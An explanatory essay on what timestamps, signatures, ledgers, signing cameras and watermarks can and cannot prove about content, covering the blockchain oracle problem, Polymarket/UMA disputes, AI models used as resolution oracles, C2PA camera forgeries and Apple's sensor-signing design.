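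Archivists can prevent some of these failures by renewing timestamps. Suppose researchers expect to break the hash function behind a photograph's old token within a few years. The archivist has a new authority stamp the photograph and the old token together, using a stronger hash function. Years later, the new token shows that the old one already existed when nobody could have forged it, so its original date still counts. The stamp must cover the photograph as well as the old token, because otherwise someone who broke the old hash function could attach a different document to that token. Haber and Stornetta had first suggested stamping only the old token, and Bayer and colleagues corrected this.

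### Disputes that a date can settle

The first use Haber and Stornetta had in mind was settling priority disputes. An inventor can timestamp the hash of a design without revealing the design, and later show that she had it before a competitor filed for a patent. The timestamp shows that she had the document by that date, but it doesn't show that she invented what was in it. Timestamped predictions need more care, because someone can secretly stamp a hundred different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.

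A latest possible date can also rule out some explanations of where a picture came from. If a picture has a reliable timestamp from 2015, an image generator built in 2022 can't have made it. For recent pictures, the date when a company built its model matters more than the release date, because its staff could have used the model before its release.

The same reasoning can expose a false caption. If the agency's archive stamped its flood photograph six years ago, and someone posts it as a picture of Tuesday's flood, the timestamp proves that the photograph shows something else. This works only if somebody stamped the photograph at the time, when they had no particular reason to.

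That is an argument for stamping records routinely. Haber and Stornetta imagined a company that stamps all its documents as it creates them, and some later turn out to be incriminating. By the time anyone knows which documents to alter, and how, they can't do it without leaving evidence. The company could save money by hashing each day's documents into a log and stamping only the log. This would also reveal whether anyone had since destroyed a document.

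## Why can a signature or a ledger not check a claim about the world?

A company that stamps its log every day makes the log hard to rewrite, but the stamp protects a false entry just as well as a true one. Programmers ran into the same limit when they tried to use Bitcoin's ledger for things other than money. They call it the oracle problem, meaning that a ledger can protect a report from change but cannot check whether the report was true. The same reasoning applies to signatures.

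### Where the name came from

Software testers were the first to use the phrase "oracle problem". They call any means of determining whether a program's output is right an oracle. If no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge, and may judge wrongly. *Understanding the Blockchain Oracle Problem* (Caldarelli, 2020) reviews both this older meaning and the one that Bitcoin users gave the phrase.

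Suppose an insurer writes a smart contract, a program on a ledger that makes payments automatically, to pay a farmer whenever the river floods. Every computer that maintains the ledger runs the program, and all must get the same result. If each one looked up the river level on a website, the figure might change between lookups and the computers could disagree. Someone therefore has to enter the river level on the ledger once, and every computer uses that entry. The person, sensor or online service that supplies the figure is called an oracle. The computers check that the entry meets the ledger's own rules, such as whether the sender has paid the fee. As Caldarelli pointed out in *Cool, But What About Oracles?* (2024), none of them checks whether the entry is true.

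Early Bitcoin developers knew that a ledger can't check claims about the world. One of them, Mike Hearn, wrote in 2011 that Bitcoin's computers "cannot measure arbitrary conditions" and would have to rely on an oracle (quoted in Caldarelli, 2025, *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*). A Reddit user called Dalovindj named the oracle problem before the smart-contract platform Ethereum launched in 2015, after noticing that gambling and crowdfunding on Bitcoin would need outside facts that the network couldn't verify. A 2017 dissertation by Egberts called oracles two steps back from decentralisation, because they bring back a single point of failure and make users trust somebody again.

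Later enthusiasts often overlooked the problem. Only 15% of 142 journal papers on practical uses of blockchains considered oracles, according to a survey cited in Caldarelli's 2020 review. A 2017 Arizona law stated that the data on such a ledger "provides an uncensored truth".

### Bad data and bad reporters

The same review, drawing on the Bitcoin author Andreas Antonopoulos, describes two ways a system built on oracles can fail. An honest, working reporter may pass on bad data, or a faulty or bribed reporter may receive good data and enter something else.

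University diplomas can fail in both ways. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has put signed academic records on the Bitcoin ledger, so an employer can check that MIT issued a diploma and that nobody has changed it. If a student paid someone else to sit the exams, an honest registrar will sign a diploma based on bad data. If a student who failed the exams bribes the registrar, the registrar will sign a false diploma even though the exam records are correct. Both diplomas pass the employer's check. The signature does stop a forger without MIT's key from issuing diplomas in MIT's name.

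Food companies have tried to trace produce in a similar way. A ledger can hold the complete history of a bitcoin because bitcoins exist only as ledger entries, but its record of a mango contains only what somebody entered. Often the company selling the mango controls the tracking system, so it can leave out anything inconvenient. The temptation is even stronger with home solar power, because a household that sells electricity through a ledger has the meter in its own home and earns more if the meter reads too high.

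### Two worlds, one file

These cases have a common structure. Let *b* stand for everything a verifier receives, including the file, the signature, the certificates, the timestamp and any ledger entries. A verifier is a program, so its answer depends only on *b* and on what it already holds, such as a trust list. Now compare two possible worlds:

- In world A, a resident tells the photographer that the bridge has collapsed, and the resident is right. The agency signs the photograph of the flooded street with the caption "the bridge has collapsed".
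- In world B, the resident is mistaken and the bridge is standing. The agency signs the same photograph with the same caption.

The photograph doesn't show the bridge, so *b* is identical in both worlds and the verifier must give the same answer in each. "True" would be wrong in world B and "false" would be wrong in world A, so the verifier can avoid the risk of a mistake only by declining to answer.

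A cleverer program or a faster computer wouldn't help, because it would still have the same input. Random guessing wouldn't help either, because each guess would be as likely in one world as in the other. A verifier that could question the agency would do better only if the agency's replies differed between the two worlds, and here they wouldn't, because everyone at the agency believes the resident.

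The same reasoning explains why signatures work for claims about origin. If nobody had used the agency's key, nobody could in practice have produced the same *b*. Similarly, nobody can construct a valid proof of a false theorem, so a computer can check a theorem from its proof alone. These claims are about data and calculations, whereas the bridge's condition can affect the file only through a person or an instrument that observes it, such as a camera. The jurisdiction rule therefore needs an assumption about the signer.

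### How much evidence the bits carry

A verifier may be unable to decide whether a claim is true while *b* is still good evidence for it. Its strength is the number by which the agency's flood report multiplied a reader's odds earlier, known as the likelihood ratio:

> P(*b* | claim true) ÷ P(*b* | claim false)

Here P(*b* | claim true) is the chance of receiving exactly these bits if the claim is true. If the bits are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and they are not evidence for or against it.

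The flood report had a ratio of 90 (90% ÷ 1%). Suppose there were no signatures and impostors published false reports in the agency's name in another 9% of the cases without a flood. The chance of a false report would rise to 10%, and the ratio would fall to 9. A reader who thought a flood was 10% likely before seeing the report would then think it 50% likely, instead of about 91%. With signatures, readers can reject the impostors' reports, which restores the ratio to 90.

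Longer keys or a more secure ledger can't raise the ratio any further, because the remaining 1% is the agency's own mistakes and lies. To reach a ratio of 900, the agency would have to reduce that share to 0.1%, perhaps by sending a second person to look.

The ratio also depends on who gains from a false report. Caldarelli's 2020 review notes that the more valuable a smart contract is, the greater the incentive to corrupt its oracle. If an agency earned its record on floods that nobody had bet on, that record is a weaker guide to a report on which ten million dollars depend.

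### Asking several reporters

Asking several reporters and accepting the majority's answer can reduce errors, but only if the reporters don't always make the same mistakes. Suppose three reporters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With eleven reporters, it is right about 98.8% of the time. If the reporters always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many there are.

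If each reporter is right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, a single report has a likelihood ratio of 4 (80 ÷ 20). Three independent reports that agree multiply the odds in favor of their answer by 64, while three copies of one report multiply them by only 4.

Valid signatures from three keys don't show that three people saw what they report. An early Bitcoin project called Orisi collected reports from several anonymous reporters, so one person could pose as many of them (a Sybil attack). Honest, named reporters can also depend on a single source. If three newspapers take the bridge story from the agency and each signs its own version, all three signatures are valid, but every version relies on the same resident's account.

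A majority can outvote the only person who knows the truth, as it could have outvoted a reporter who had walked to the bridge and found it standing. Services that supply prices to ledgers often average them over time to limit the effect of a sudden false price, but Caldarelli (2025) points out that unusual values are not necessarily wrong.

### Paying people to report the truth

Another approach is to make false reports expensive. Polymarket has tried this on a large scale. It is a prediction market, where people bet on questions such as whether two countries will sign a treaty by a given date. A "yes" share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For many of its questions, Polymarket decides what happened through a system called UMA:

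1. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit.
2. Others have a set period, usually between two hours and two days, in which to challenge it. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. In the newer versions of Polymarket's software, a first challenge normally starts a fresh round of proposals.
4. If someone challenges again, the holders of UMA's digital token vote. Holders with more tokens at stake have more votes, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their stake.

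Disputes are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals up to the end of November 2025, or about 1%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,334 among 2,123,464 proposals up to the start of September 2026, or about 0.2%. Many disputes are about timing rather than facts. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the challenges it studied arose because someone had proposed an answer too early. These figures suggest that the system usually runs smoothly, but an unchallenged answer isn't necessarily right. Perhaps nobody checked it, or nobody thought a challenge was worth the deposit.

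The vote relies on each holder expecting the others to choose the truth because it is the obvious answer to agree on. Game theorists call such an answer a Schelling point. But voters who disagree with the majority are penalised even if they are right. *SoK* (2025), an overview of decentralised prediction markets, warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if a large holder backs a false answer. At the time, five digital wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision.

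In March 2025, a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April had about $7 million in trades. Ukraine hadn't agreed to a deal when somebody proposed resolving the market as "yes". Others challenged the proposal, but token holders voted to uphold it. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* relays an allegation that one holder used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. The ledger recorded the votes and payments as designed, but it had no way of comparing them with events in Kyiv. Vigna's *Prediction markets are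 unreliable truth machines* (July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

Some disputes are about what words mean. In 2025, traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and the vote went to "no". More cameras at the summit wouldn't have settled the argument, because both sides had seen the clothes and somebody had to rule on whether they counted as a suit. A year later, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent", as Dina reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026).

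Liu and colleagues propose a system with stronger penalties. Suppose an event has clearly happened, and an attacker buys a million "no" shares for two cents each. If the attacker can swing the vote to "no", the shares will pay a dollar each, for a profit of $980,000. In the proposed system, people who vote for a false answer can lose their stake, and a disputed market is accepted for settlement only if swinging the vote would put at least as much stake at risk as the attacker stands to gain. The researchers prove that this makes manipulation unprofitable in every market the system accepts. In a simulation based on past Polymarket data, 99% of those markets needed no more than about $120 in rewards for voters under the main assumptions.

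Before anyone can punish a false vote, though, someone has to establish that it was false. The system relies on a trusted reviewer for this, and anyone who posts a deposit can appeal to that reviewer. The penalties therefore depend on the reviewer getting the facts right, and they also have to match the attacker's real gain, which the system estimates from the money in the market. But a government that badly wanted the public to believe in a minerals deal might accept the loss.

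### AI models as reporters

AI models can read news reports far more cheaply than a crowd of voters can. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 questions that staff at the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. For each question, the models received the same set of up to ten web sources. Each model answered yes or no and gave its confidence level.

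The best single model was right 82.42% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 83.43% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a simple majority would have been right about 91% of the time. But the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

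| How the three models answered | Questions | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, with high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| All agreed, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.82% |

Kota suggests letting the models settle the first group, about 47% of the questions, and sending the rest to people. That could save a lot of work. Disagreement between the models was clearly a useful warning, but agreement was a less reliable sign of accuracy. The majority was wrong on about 203 questions, and the models had been unanimous on roughly 114 of those.

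One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten articles mentioned it, so all three models reasonably answered no. Giving every model the same articles probably made their errors more correlated, and models that searched separately might have done better. The 97.87% figure may also be slightly too high, because Kota set the threshold for high confidence using the same questions. Newer models are much stronger and would probably misread fewer articles. They might also detect that a set of articles was out of date, but they still couldn't learn that Powell hosted from articles that didn't mention him.

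Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and reconsider, but accuracy was then only about 76%. The paper attributes the drop to confident models persuading others to adopt wrong answers. However, 45 answers changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of only two, so most of the drop must have had some other cause.

Testing an AI reporter also requires a correct answer to compare its answer with. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave models web access and asked them to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The best model matched UMA's final ruling 89.58% of the time. This figure measures agreement with the ruling, so a model that correctly found no minerals deal would have been marked wrong.

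Caldarelli (2025) concludes that AI can help oracles filter data, choose sources and spot anomalies, but can't remove their dependence on unverified outside information.

### Proving what a website sent

Several tools try to remove the human reporter by proving that a particular website sent particular data. An ordinary secure connection can't prove this to a third party. The website's certificate shows the user's browser which site it has reached, but the browser and the site then protect the page with keys they both hold. The user could invent a page and protect it with the same keys, so a saved copy doesn't prove to anyone else that the site sent it.

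Town Crier connects to the website from inside a sealed-off part of a processor, which signs what the website sent. DECO and TLSNotary split the user's keys with a second party during the connection, so the user can't invent a reply alone. Someone who relies on Town Crier has to trust the processor's maker. An outside reader who relies on DECO or TLSNotary has to trust that the user and the second party didn't work together.

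If these assumptions hold, the tools largely prevent a reporter from misquoting a website, but they do nothing about bad data on the website itself. Caldarelli (2025) makes this point about Oraclize, an early service of this type. Its proofs could show that nobody had altered the data in transit, but not that the data were true.

Suppose a reader receives cryptographic proof that the highways department's website listed the bridge as closed at 2:30 p.m. on Tuesday. An intruder may have changed the page, or an official may have seen the agency's caption at 2:10 and updated the page as a precaution, without sending an inspector. In the second case, the page would seem to confirm the caption independently, although both reports came from the same resident.

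### Can incentives and corroboration solve the problem?

One objection is that the two-worlds argument would also rule out most knowledge of distant events. Almost all of that knowledge comes from other people's reports, and any of those reports could exist in a world where it was false. Yet people do know that distant bridges have fallen. A reader who believes several witnesses is doing more than guessing if they saw the bridge from different places, had no chance to agree on a story and would lose their jobs for lying.

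The objection is right about knowledge, but it doesn't give the verifier a way to check the claim. Incentives and corroboration raise the likelihood ratio, sometimes enormously, by making the same reports less likely if the claim is false. To rely on that higher ratio, the reader needs reasons to think that the witnesses looked, that they didn't copy one another and that they had more to lose than to gain by lying. A signature on each report doesn't establish any of this, but it does establish whose report it is, so that people can reward, punish or remember the right person.

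How well incentives work seems to depend on how easily people can find the answer and who has the power to decide the outcome. On Polymarket, most proposals concern outcomes that anyone can look up, and very few lead to a dispute. The outcome of the minerals market was also easy to check, but the people who could check it didn't have enough votes.

Caldarelli's 2020 review concludes that the more people trust a system, the less the oracle problem affects it. Caldarelli considers universities the easiest case, because they have long-standing reputations and employers already rely on their word. Home energy is among the hardest, because each household controls its own meter. For cases in between, Caldarelli recommends a "trust model", an explanation of why the reporter wouldn't cheat. For example, producers of some regulated foods can be fined or lose their licence for giving false information.

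The conclusion is sound for cheating by the institution itself. Caldarelli (2025) calls the idea that a renowned institution would upload a fake certificate "hilarious." But even an honest, renowned university can record bad data, because students can deceive it and its staff can make mistakes.

A ledger therefore also adds least where the oracle problem is mildest. An employer who trusts MIT needs only MIT's signature to know that a diploma is genuine. Caldarelli (2025) makes a similar point about the shipping company Maersk's abandoned blockchain project. If participants must still rely on third parties, a blockchain becomes a slow and expensive version of an ordinary system.

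The news agency is more like the university than like the household with a meter. A public ledger would add little for readers who already know the agency's record and can check its signature, beyond a date and some protection against the agency later denying that it issued an embarrassing caption.

That record is still a better guide to the flood than to the bridge, which the photographer never went to see. Before signing, the agency could label the flood statement "seen by our photographer" and the bridge statement "according to a resident". Software couldn't check those labels either, but readers could give the second statement less weight. If the agency kept labelling hearsay as observation, its signed captions would be evidence against it.

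## Can a camera that signs its pictures prove that a scene happened?

Leica, Sony, Nikon and Google have built C2PA signing into cameras or phones, according to Rechsteiner's *«Apple Reference Image»* (2026), and Apple has added a system of its own. If a device signs each picture at the moment of capture, nobody has a chance to retouch the file first, so the signature can be good evidence that a camera recorded the picture. It can't prove that the scene was what it seemed to be, because a camera records only the light that reaches it, whether that light comes from a flood, a film set or a picture on a screen.

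### From light to signature

Suppose the photographer's camera signs the picture of the flooded street. Light from the street passes through the lens to the sensor, which turns it into numbers. A processor turns the numbers into a viewable picture, and a key inside the camera signs the result. To reason back from the file to the street, a reader has to trust something at every link:

| Link | What the reader has to trust |
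|---|---|
| Scene | Nobody staged the flood or put a screen in front of the camera |
| Lens | The photographer's position and framing don't mislead |
| Sensor | The numbers came from this sensor, and nobody fed in others |
| Processor | The software didn't add, remove or invent anything important |
| Protected key | It stays secret and signs only pictures that the camera took |
| File | The validator checks the signature and certificate properly |

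A validator's checks on the file can't confirm any of the earlier links. The processor matters because a sensor's raw readings aren't yet a picture. Each point on most sensors measures only one colour, so software has to estimate the other two, a step called demosaicing. The software then adjusts the brightness and compresses the result, and many phones also merge several exposures. Even if nobody has tampered with the software, the picture therefore differs from what the sensor measured.

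Camera makers have usually signed the picture at the end of this processing. Apple (2026) cites two weaknesses in that approach as reasons for choosing a different design. An attacker could feed false pixel data into the connection from the sensor, or take over the operating system and change the picture before the device signs it. Signing the raw readings at the sensor avoids both problems, but more software must then process the signed data before anyone can view them.

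### Attestation and assurance levels

Before a certificate authority gives a phone a certificate, it needs some reason to believe that the phone is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its camera app. Attestation is meant to supply that reason. It is a signed report by a device about which software it is running and in what state. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe how Google uses it on the Pixel 10:

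1. A security chip in the phone creates a signing key and keeps the secret half inside.
2. The phone's hardware signs a report. It states that the phone is genuine, that it started up with a certified version of Android, how recently it received security updates, which app asked for the key, and that the key is inside the chip.
3. Google's certificate authority checks the report and issues a certificate.
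4. The camera app uses the key for one picture only. Nobody can link two pictures by their keys, which protects a photographer who posts some pictures anonymously.

C2PA's conformance program assigns products assurance levels based on how well they protect this process. Level 2 is the highest defined so far. The Pixel Camera app had reached it by September 2025, when, according to Lynch and Hanna, only Android offered what a mobile app needed to qualify. Since version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can include the level, so a validator could show readers whether a picture came from a well-protected device. But in January 2026, Young and colleagues noted that C2PA had no guidance on how to display the level.

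Young and colleagues also concluded that a conventional camera or recorder working offline can't support high-confidence results. By "high confidence" they mean that, under defined conditions, someone can verify the claims about a file's origin and edits with certainty. A data centre's administrators want the signing service to work properly, but a camera or recorder belongs to the person who may want to cheat. The owner of an ordinary computer can replace or modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Hardware can prevent the owner from copying the key, but it does much less to prevent an unauthorised program from using it.

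Their remedy is a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that the rest of the device can't alter. They warn that the data's path into the enclave also needs protection, because an enclave that signs whatever it receives will sign forgeries too. They consider personal computers the hardest case and expect cameras to vary, because only some expensive models contain secure chips. They call the problem "relatively tractable" on phones, which can detect when an owner has taken full control of the system, and cite the Pixel as an example.

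Sending every picture to a data centre for signing would avoid some of these difficulties, but Young and colleagues recognise that people in high-risk situations may have no connection or may not want to use one.

### The Nikon that signed an AI image

The revoked signature on which two certified validators disagreed came from a Nikon Z6 III. Golaszewski and colleagues report that Adam Horshack had demonstrated how to make the camera sign an AI-generated image. He didn't need to steal its key, because the camera itself did the signing. The signature was supposed to mean that the picture came from a scene in front of the lens, but the camera could sign a picture without establishing that.

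Nikon responded by revoking the camera's certificate in November 2025. But revocation protects only those who check whether a certificate has been revoked, and Adobe's Inspect tool was still accepting the signature months later.

Revocation also works less well for a design flaw than for a stolen key. After a theft, trusted timestamps can show which pictures were signed before it, so those pictures can keep their credentials. A design flaw exists from the feature's release, so there may be no date before which signatures can be trusted. The maker can either leave possible forgeries with valid credentials or revoke the credentials of genuine pictures along with them.

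### The Pixel that passed attestation

On 25 August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image with a valid credential identifying it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He also posted a video that YouTube falsely labelled "captured with a camera". Buchanan (2026) says in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that he chose the Pixel because it had the strongest protection available under the C2PA standard.

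Attestation covers only certain facts about a phone, such as whether its startup lock is closed, whether the operating system is the maker's own and whether it is up to date. If an owner takes control by the official route, the startup lock opens and Google refuses to issue a certificate. If an attacker takes control by exploiting a flaw, all these facts can stay the same, so the attestation report is still accurate. The attacker can then have the security chip sign any file, even though the chip keeps the key secret.

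The usual defence is to require recent security updates. Buchanan gives several reasons why that isn't enough:

- With some help from AI models, people were finding flaws faster than Google could fix them, and even fully updated Pixels were vulnerable when he wrote.
- Governments and phone-forensics companies collect flaws that nobody else knows about, and he regards them as exactly the groups that shouldn't be able to forge signatures.
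- Makers mostly can't repair hardware weaknesses in phones they have already sold. There are exceptions, since his original hardware method stopped working on a Samsung phone after an update.

Buchanan says he had told the relevant parties at least 90 days earlier. After he published, Google appears to have removed the label from his video, and he linked to another forged one. Lynch and Hanna had written a year earlier that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and on keeping both updated. Their warning was fair, but updating doesn't fix a flaw until a patch is available.

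He concludes that C2PA on Android is broken and that nobody can realistically patch it. That seems right if the standard has to withstand a determined attacker who has physical access to the phone. His demonstration shows that even the highest assurance level doesn't rule out forgery. It doesn't show how many forgeries are in circulation, and most people who photograph a flood aren't trying to fake one.

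The Pixel's privacy design may also make it harder to limit the damage from a compromised phone. Google says that even it can't use the credentials to link a person's pictures to one another. If so, it presumably can't find all the pictures from one compromised phone and revoke their certificates, although it could revoke the certificate of a known forgery.

### Apple's digital negative

Apple announced its own system, Apple Reference Image, two weeks after Buchanan's post. It is an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. In *Apple's Verified Photography System*, Schneier (2026) described it as released by early October. According to MacTechNews' *Echtheitsbeweis bei Fotos*, it was unavailable in China and the European Union at launch, and Apple gave no reason.

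Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains the design in plain terms. Gregory, who works for the human rights organisation WITNESS and received a briefing from Apple before the launch, has argued for such cameras for more than a decade. The process has four main steps:

1. The sensor restarts in a special mode and signs the raw pixels immediately after capture, before the operating system receives them. It uses a key that it created in the factory and never releases.
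2. A separate security chip signs details such as the zoom. A factory record shows that the chip and the sensor belong to the same phone.
3. The phone stores the signed data as a "digital negative".
4. If the photographer chooses to develop the negative, the phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers designed so that even Apple can't see the data. The servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and have Apple's signing service sign it.

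If the sensor works as Apple describes, someone who took over the phone's operating system, as Buchanan did with the Pixel, still couldn't make the sensor sign a chosen file. The design also improves on the timestamps discussed earlier, because it dates the picture as well as the signature. The phone fetches a signed time from Apple about every 15 minutes on average, and the sensor signs the latest one together with the pixels. Since the sensor signs only what it has just captured, the picture can't have been taken before that time. The phone fetches another signed time afterwards to set the latest possible date. If the phone has been offline, the two times are further apart. Rechsteiner explains that if Apple can't verify the earlier time, it substitutes 31 March 2026, because the feature didn't exist before then.

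Apple can revoke a single picture or every picture from one sensor because it keeps a private record of which sensor took which picture. Google's design seems to rule out such a record. The reader's device checks for revocation against a list it already holds, so nobody learns which picture the reader is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues had recommended such lists for C2PA, but its specification forbids using them to check revocation.

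Readers now have to trust Apple instead of a series of editing programs. Experts can inspect the software that develops the negatives, but not the AI model that the servers use to score whether the data have the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. Gregory accepts this secrecy because publishing the model would help forgers. The power to revoke pictures also creates a risk. A commenter on Schneier's blog asked what would stop someone from compromising a journalist's phone to discredit all the pictures from it. Revoking single pictures would limit the damage, but only if Apple could tell the false ones from the real ones.

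### What perfect hardware would still miss

Even if nobody could break into the sensor, the processor or the key, a forger could generate a picture of a flooded street, display it on a large, sharp screen and photograph the screen. The sensor would correctly record the light from the screen, and the signature would be genuine. Before Apple's launch, Buchanan suggested that the company's control of both hardware and software might push attackers towards this method. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection after the launch.

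Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens. The test of the sensor's physical characteristics wouldn't necessarily catch one, because a picture of a screen consists of real sensor data. One of Apple's main requirements is "semantic authenticity", which it defines as showing faithfully what the sensor captured, and a photograph of a screen can meet that definition.

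Designers can make this attack harder by having the camera record more than a flat image:

- **Depth.** A screen is flat and a street isn't. Sony's system for news cameras records depth information with the picture for this reason. But a phone's laser depth sensor reaches only a few metres, so it may reveal a nearby monitor but can't measure a bridge across a river. Flat subjects can also be legitimate, as when a journalist photographs a leaked document.
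- **Motion.** In a video from a hand-held camera, a nearby lamp post shifts against the houses behind it, while everything on a flat screen shifts together. Software can compare the shift with readings from the phone's motion sensor. Film studios can already imitate the effect with large LED walls that redraw the background as the camera moves, so a well-equipped forger could do the same.
- **Several cameras.** Pictures from different places should agree about the shape of the street, the light and the height of the water. A forger would need to make a consistent set, which is harder than making one picture, though a detailed computer model of the street would supply all the views.

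The camera has to protect the depth and motion readings as carefully as the pixels, because otherwise an attacker could simply add false ones.

Corroboration also conflicts with privacy. If five signed pictures of the flood appear online, they could come from five people or from one person with one phone. Apple designed its system so that an outside observer can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone, and Google's one-picture keys have the same effect. A newsroom that knows the photographers can count them, but the public can't tell from the signatures how many there were.

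None of these measures helps much against staging. If a film crew floods a street with pumps, the water has depth and moves correctly, and fifty untampered cameras will record the same flood. Pictures that show the pumps, or dry ground in the next street, might expose the staging, but someone has to think to look for them.

Misleading viewers through framing takes even less effort. The photographer can point the camera away from the standing bridge and sign a picture in which every pixel is real. An Apple negative contains the full frame whatever zoom the photographer used, according to Apple guidance quoted by a commenter on Schneier's blog. Sharing the negative could therefore expose some misleading crops, but the full frame still can't show what was behind the camera.

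### Proving a crop without showing the original

Newspapers rarely publish a picture exactly as the camera took it. Once an editor crops it, readers have to trust the editing software's record of what changed. Publishing the signed original would solve that, but it might show the face of a bystander the editor cropped out for safety.

A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this choice. It is a piece of data that convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind the statement. In this case the editor's software proves:

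> I know an original picture O and a signature s such that
> s is a valid signature on O under the camera's public key, and
> P = Crop(O)

The reader's software receives the published picture, the public key and the proof, but never the signed original. If the proof system is secure, nobody can in practice produce a valid proof without having a signed original from which the permitted edit gives exactly the published picture. Permitted edits must be operations that a program can define exactly, such as cropping, resizing or converting to black and white. If the editor also paints out a car, the editing software can't produce the proof, because the result no longer matches any permitted edit.

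The main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to make the proof, because proving every step of hashing the original and making the edit takes far more work than carrying them out. In *VerITAS*, Datta, Chen and Boneh (2024) measured the time and cost for pictures of about 30 megapixels, or 90 megabytes of data. When the signer was a device with little computing power, such as a camera, making a proof took just over thirteen minutes and cost about $0.54 in rented computing. A more powerful signer can do extra work when it signs, which reduced the time to just over three minutes and the cost to $0.13. In both cases, a web browser could check the proof in less than two seconds.

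At those prices, an agency that published a thousand pictures a day would spend between $130 and $540 a day. A large agency could afford that, but thirteen minutes is a long delay for breaking news. Apple's servers also turn a private negative into a public picture, but readers rely on the security of the servers and on experts who inspect the software, instead of on a mathematical proof.

The proof shows which type of edit the editor made, but not whether the edit was fair. The software would permit a crop that removes the standing bridge. It could publish the crop's position as part of the proof, so readers would at least know they were seeing only the right-hand third of the frame. The proof would still be valid if the original was a photograph of a screen or came from a compromised phone.

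### Cost, skill and responsibility

Signed capture changes which forgeries are easy:

| Way to mislead people about the flood | What it takes | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an unsigned AI picture | An image model and a few seconds | Missing facts or conflicting pictures |
| Take over a signing phone | A working exploit | Discovery, then revocation that validators check |
| Photograph a screen | A good screen and careful lighting | Depth, motion or traces of the screen |
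| Stage the flood | People, pumps and a street | Witnesses and cameras nearby |
| Leave the bridge out of the frame | Nothing beyond the camera | A wider picture, or a visit |

If readers insist on a signature, a forger can no longer use the easiest method in the table and needs some equipment, skill or help. This could stop many casual fakes, such as a false insurance claim for a few hundred dollars. It is much weaker protection when an election or a war gives a government a reason to pay for the forgery. A signature requirement also doesn't make it any harder to mislead through framing.

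Forging a signed picture can also suddenly become easier. Buchanan began with an attack on the phone's hardware, which took specialist knowledge. By the time he published, other people had released software that made the attack far easier. After such a release, a signature from an affected phone is much weaker evidence than before, although it looks the same to a reader.

Who the public can hold responsible for a picture depends on who signed it. Apple signs the pictures itself because a public credential could endanger a photographer in a conflict zone, and Gregory counts this separation of trust from identity among the system's strengths. As a result, the public can hold Apple responsible for a faulty sensor or a leaked key, but can't tell from the signature who photographed a staged flood.

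A news agency can fill that gap by adding its own signature to the picture while keeping the photographer's name private. Apple then vouches that a sensor recorded the picture, and the agency vouches for what it shows. If the water turns out to have come from pumps, readers can trust the agency less next time, and the agency knows which photographer to ask.

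## What does a detected watermark show?

A detected watermark is usually good evidence that a particular AI system produced or altered at least part of a file. It isn't evidence that the content is accurate or inaccurate. AI companies hide the mark in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, so it can survive a screenshot or a copy and paste that would remove a Content Credential. Unlike a signature, which either matches a file or doesn't, a watermark can match to varying degrees, so someone has to decide how strong a match counts as a detection.

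A watermark detector looks for a mark that was deliberately added, while a general "AI detector" looks for typical traces of generated content in unmarked files. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its watermark for pictures, describes AI detectors as generally less reliable and adds that even a reliable one usually couldn't establish which system a picture came from.

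### Counting matching bits

Suppose an image generator hides the same 256-bit message in every picture by making tiny changes to the pixels. The detector reads 256 bits from any file and compares them with the message. An unmarked photograph contains no message, so whether each bit matches is like a coin toss. On average 128 bits match, with a standard deviation of 8 (√(256 × ½ × ½)). If the detector requires 192 matches, which is eight standard deviations above the average, the chance that an unmarked photograph triggers it is less than one in a million billion.

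This threshold also lets the detector find the mark when compression or cropping has spoiled up to 64 of the 256 bits. A higher threshold would make false alarms even rarer, but the detector would miss more marked pictures.

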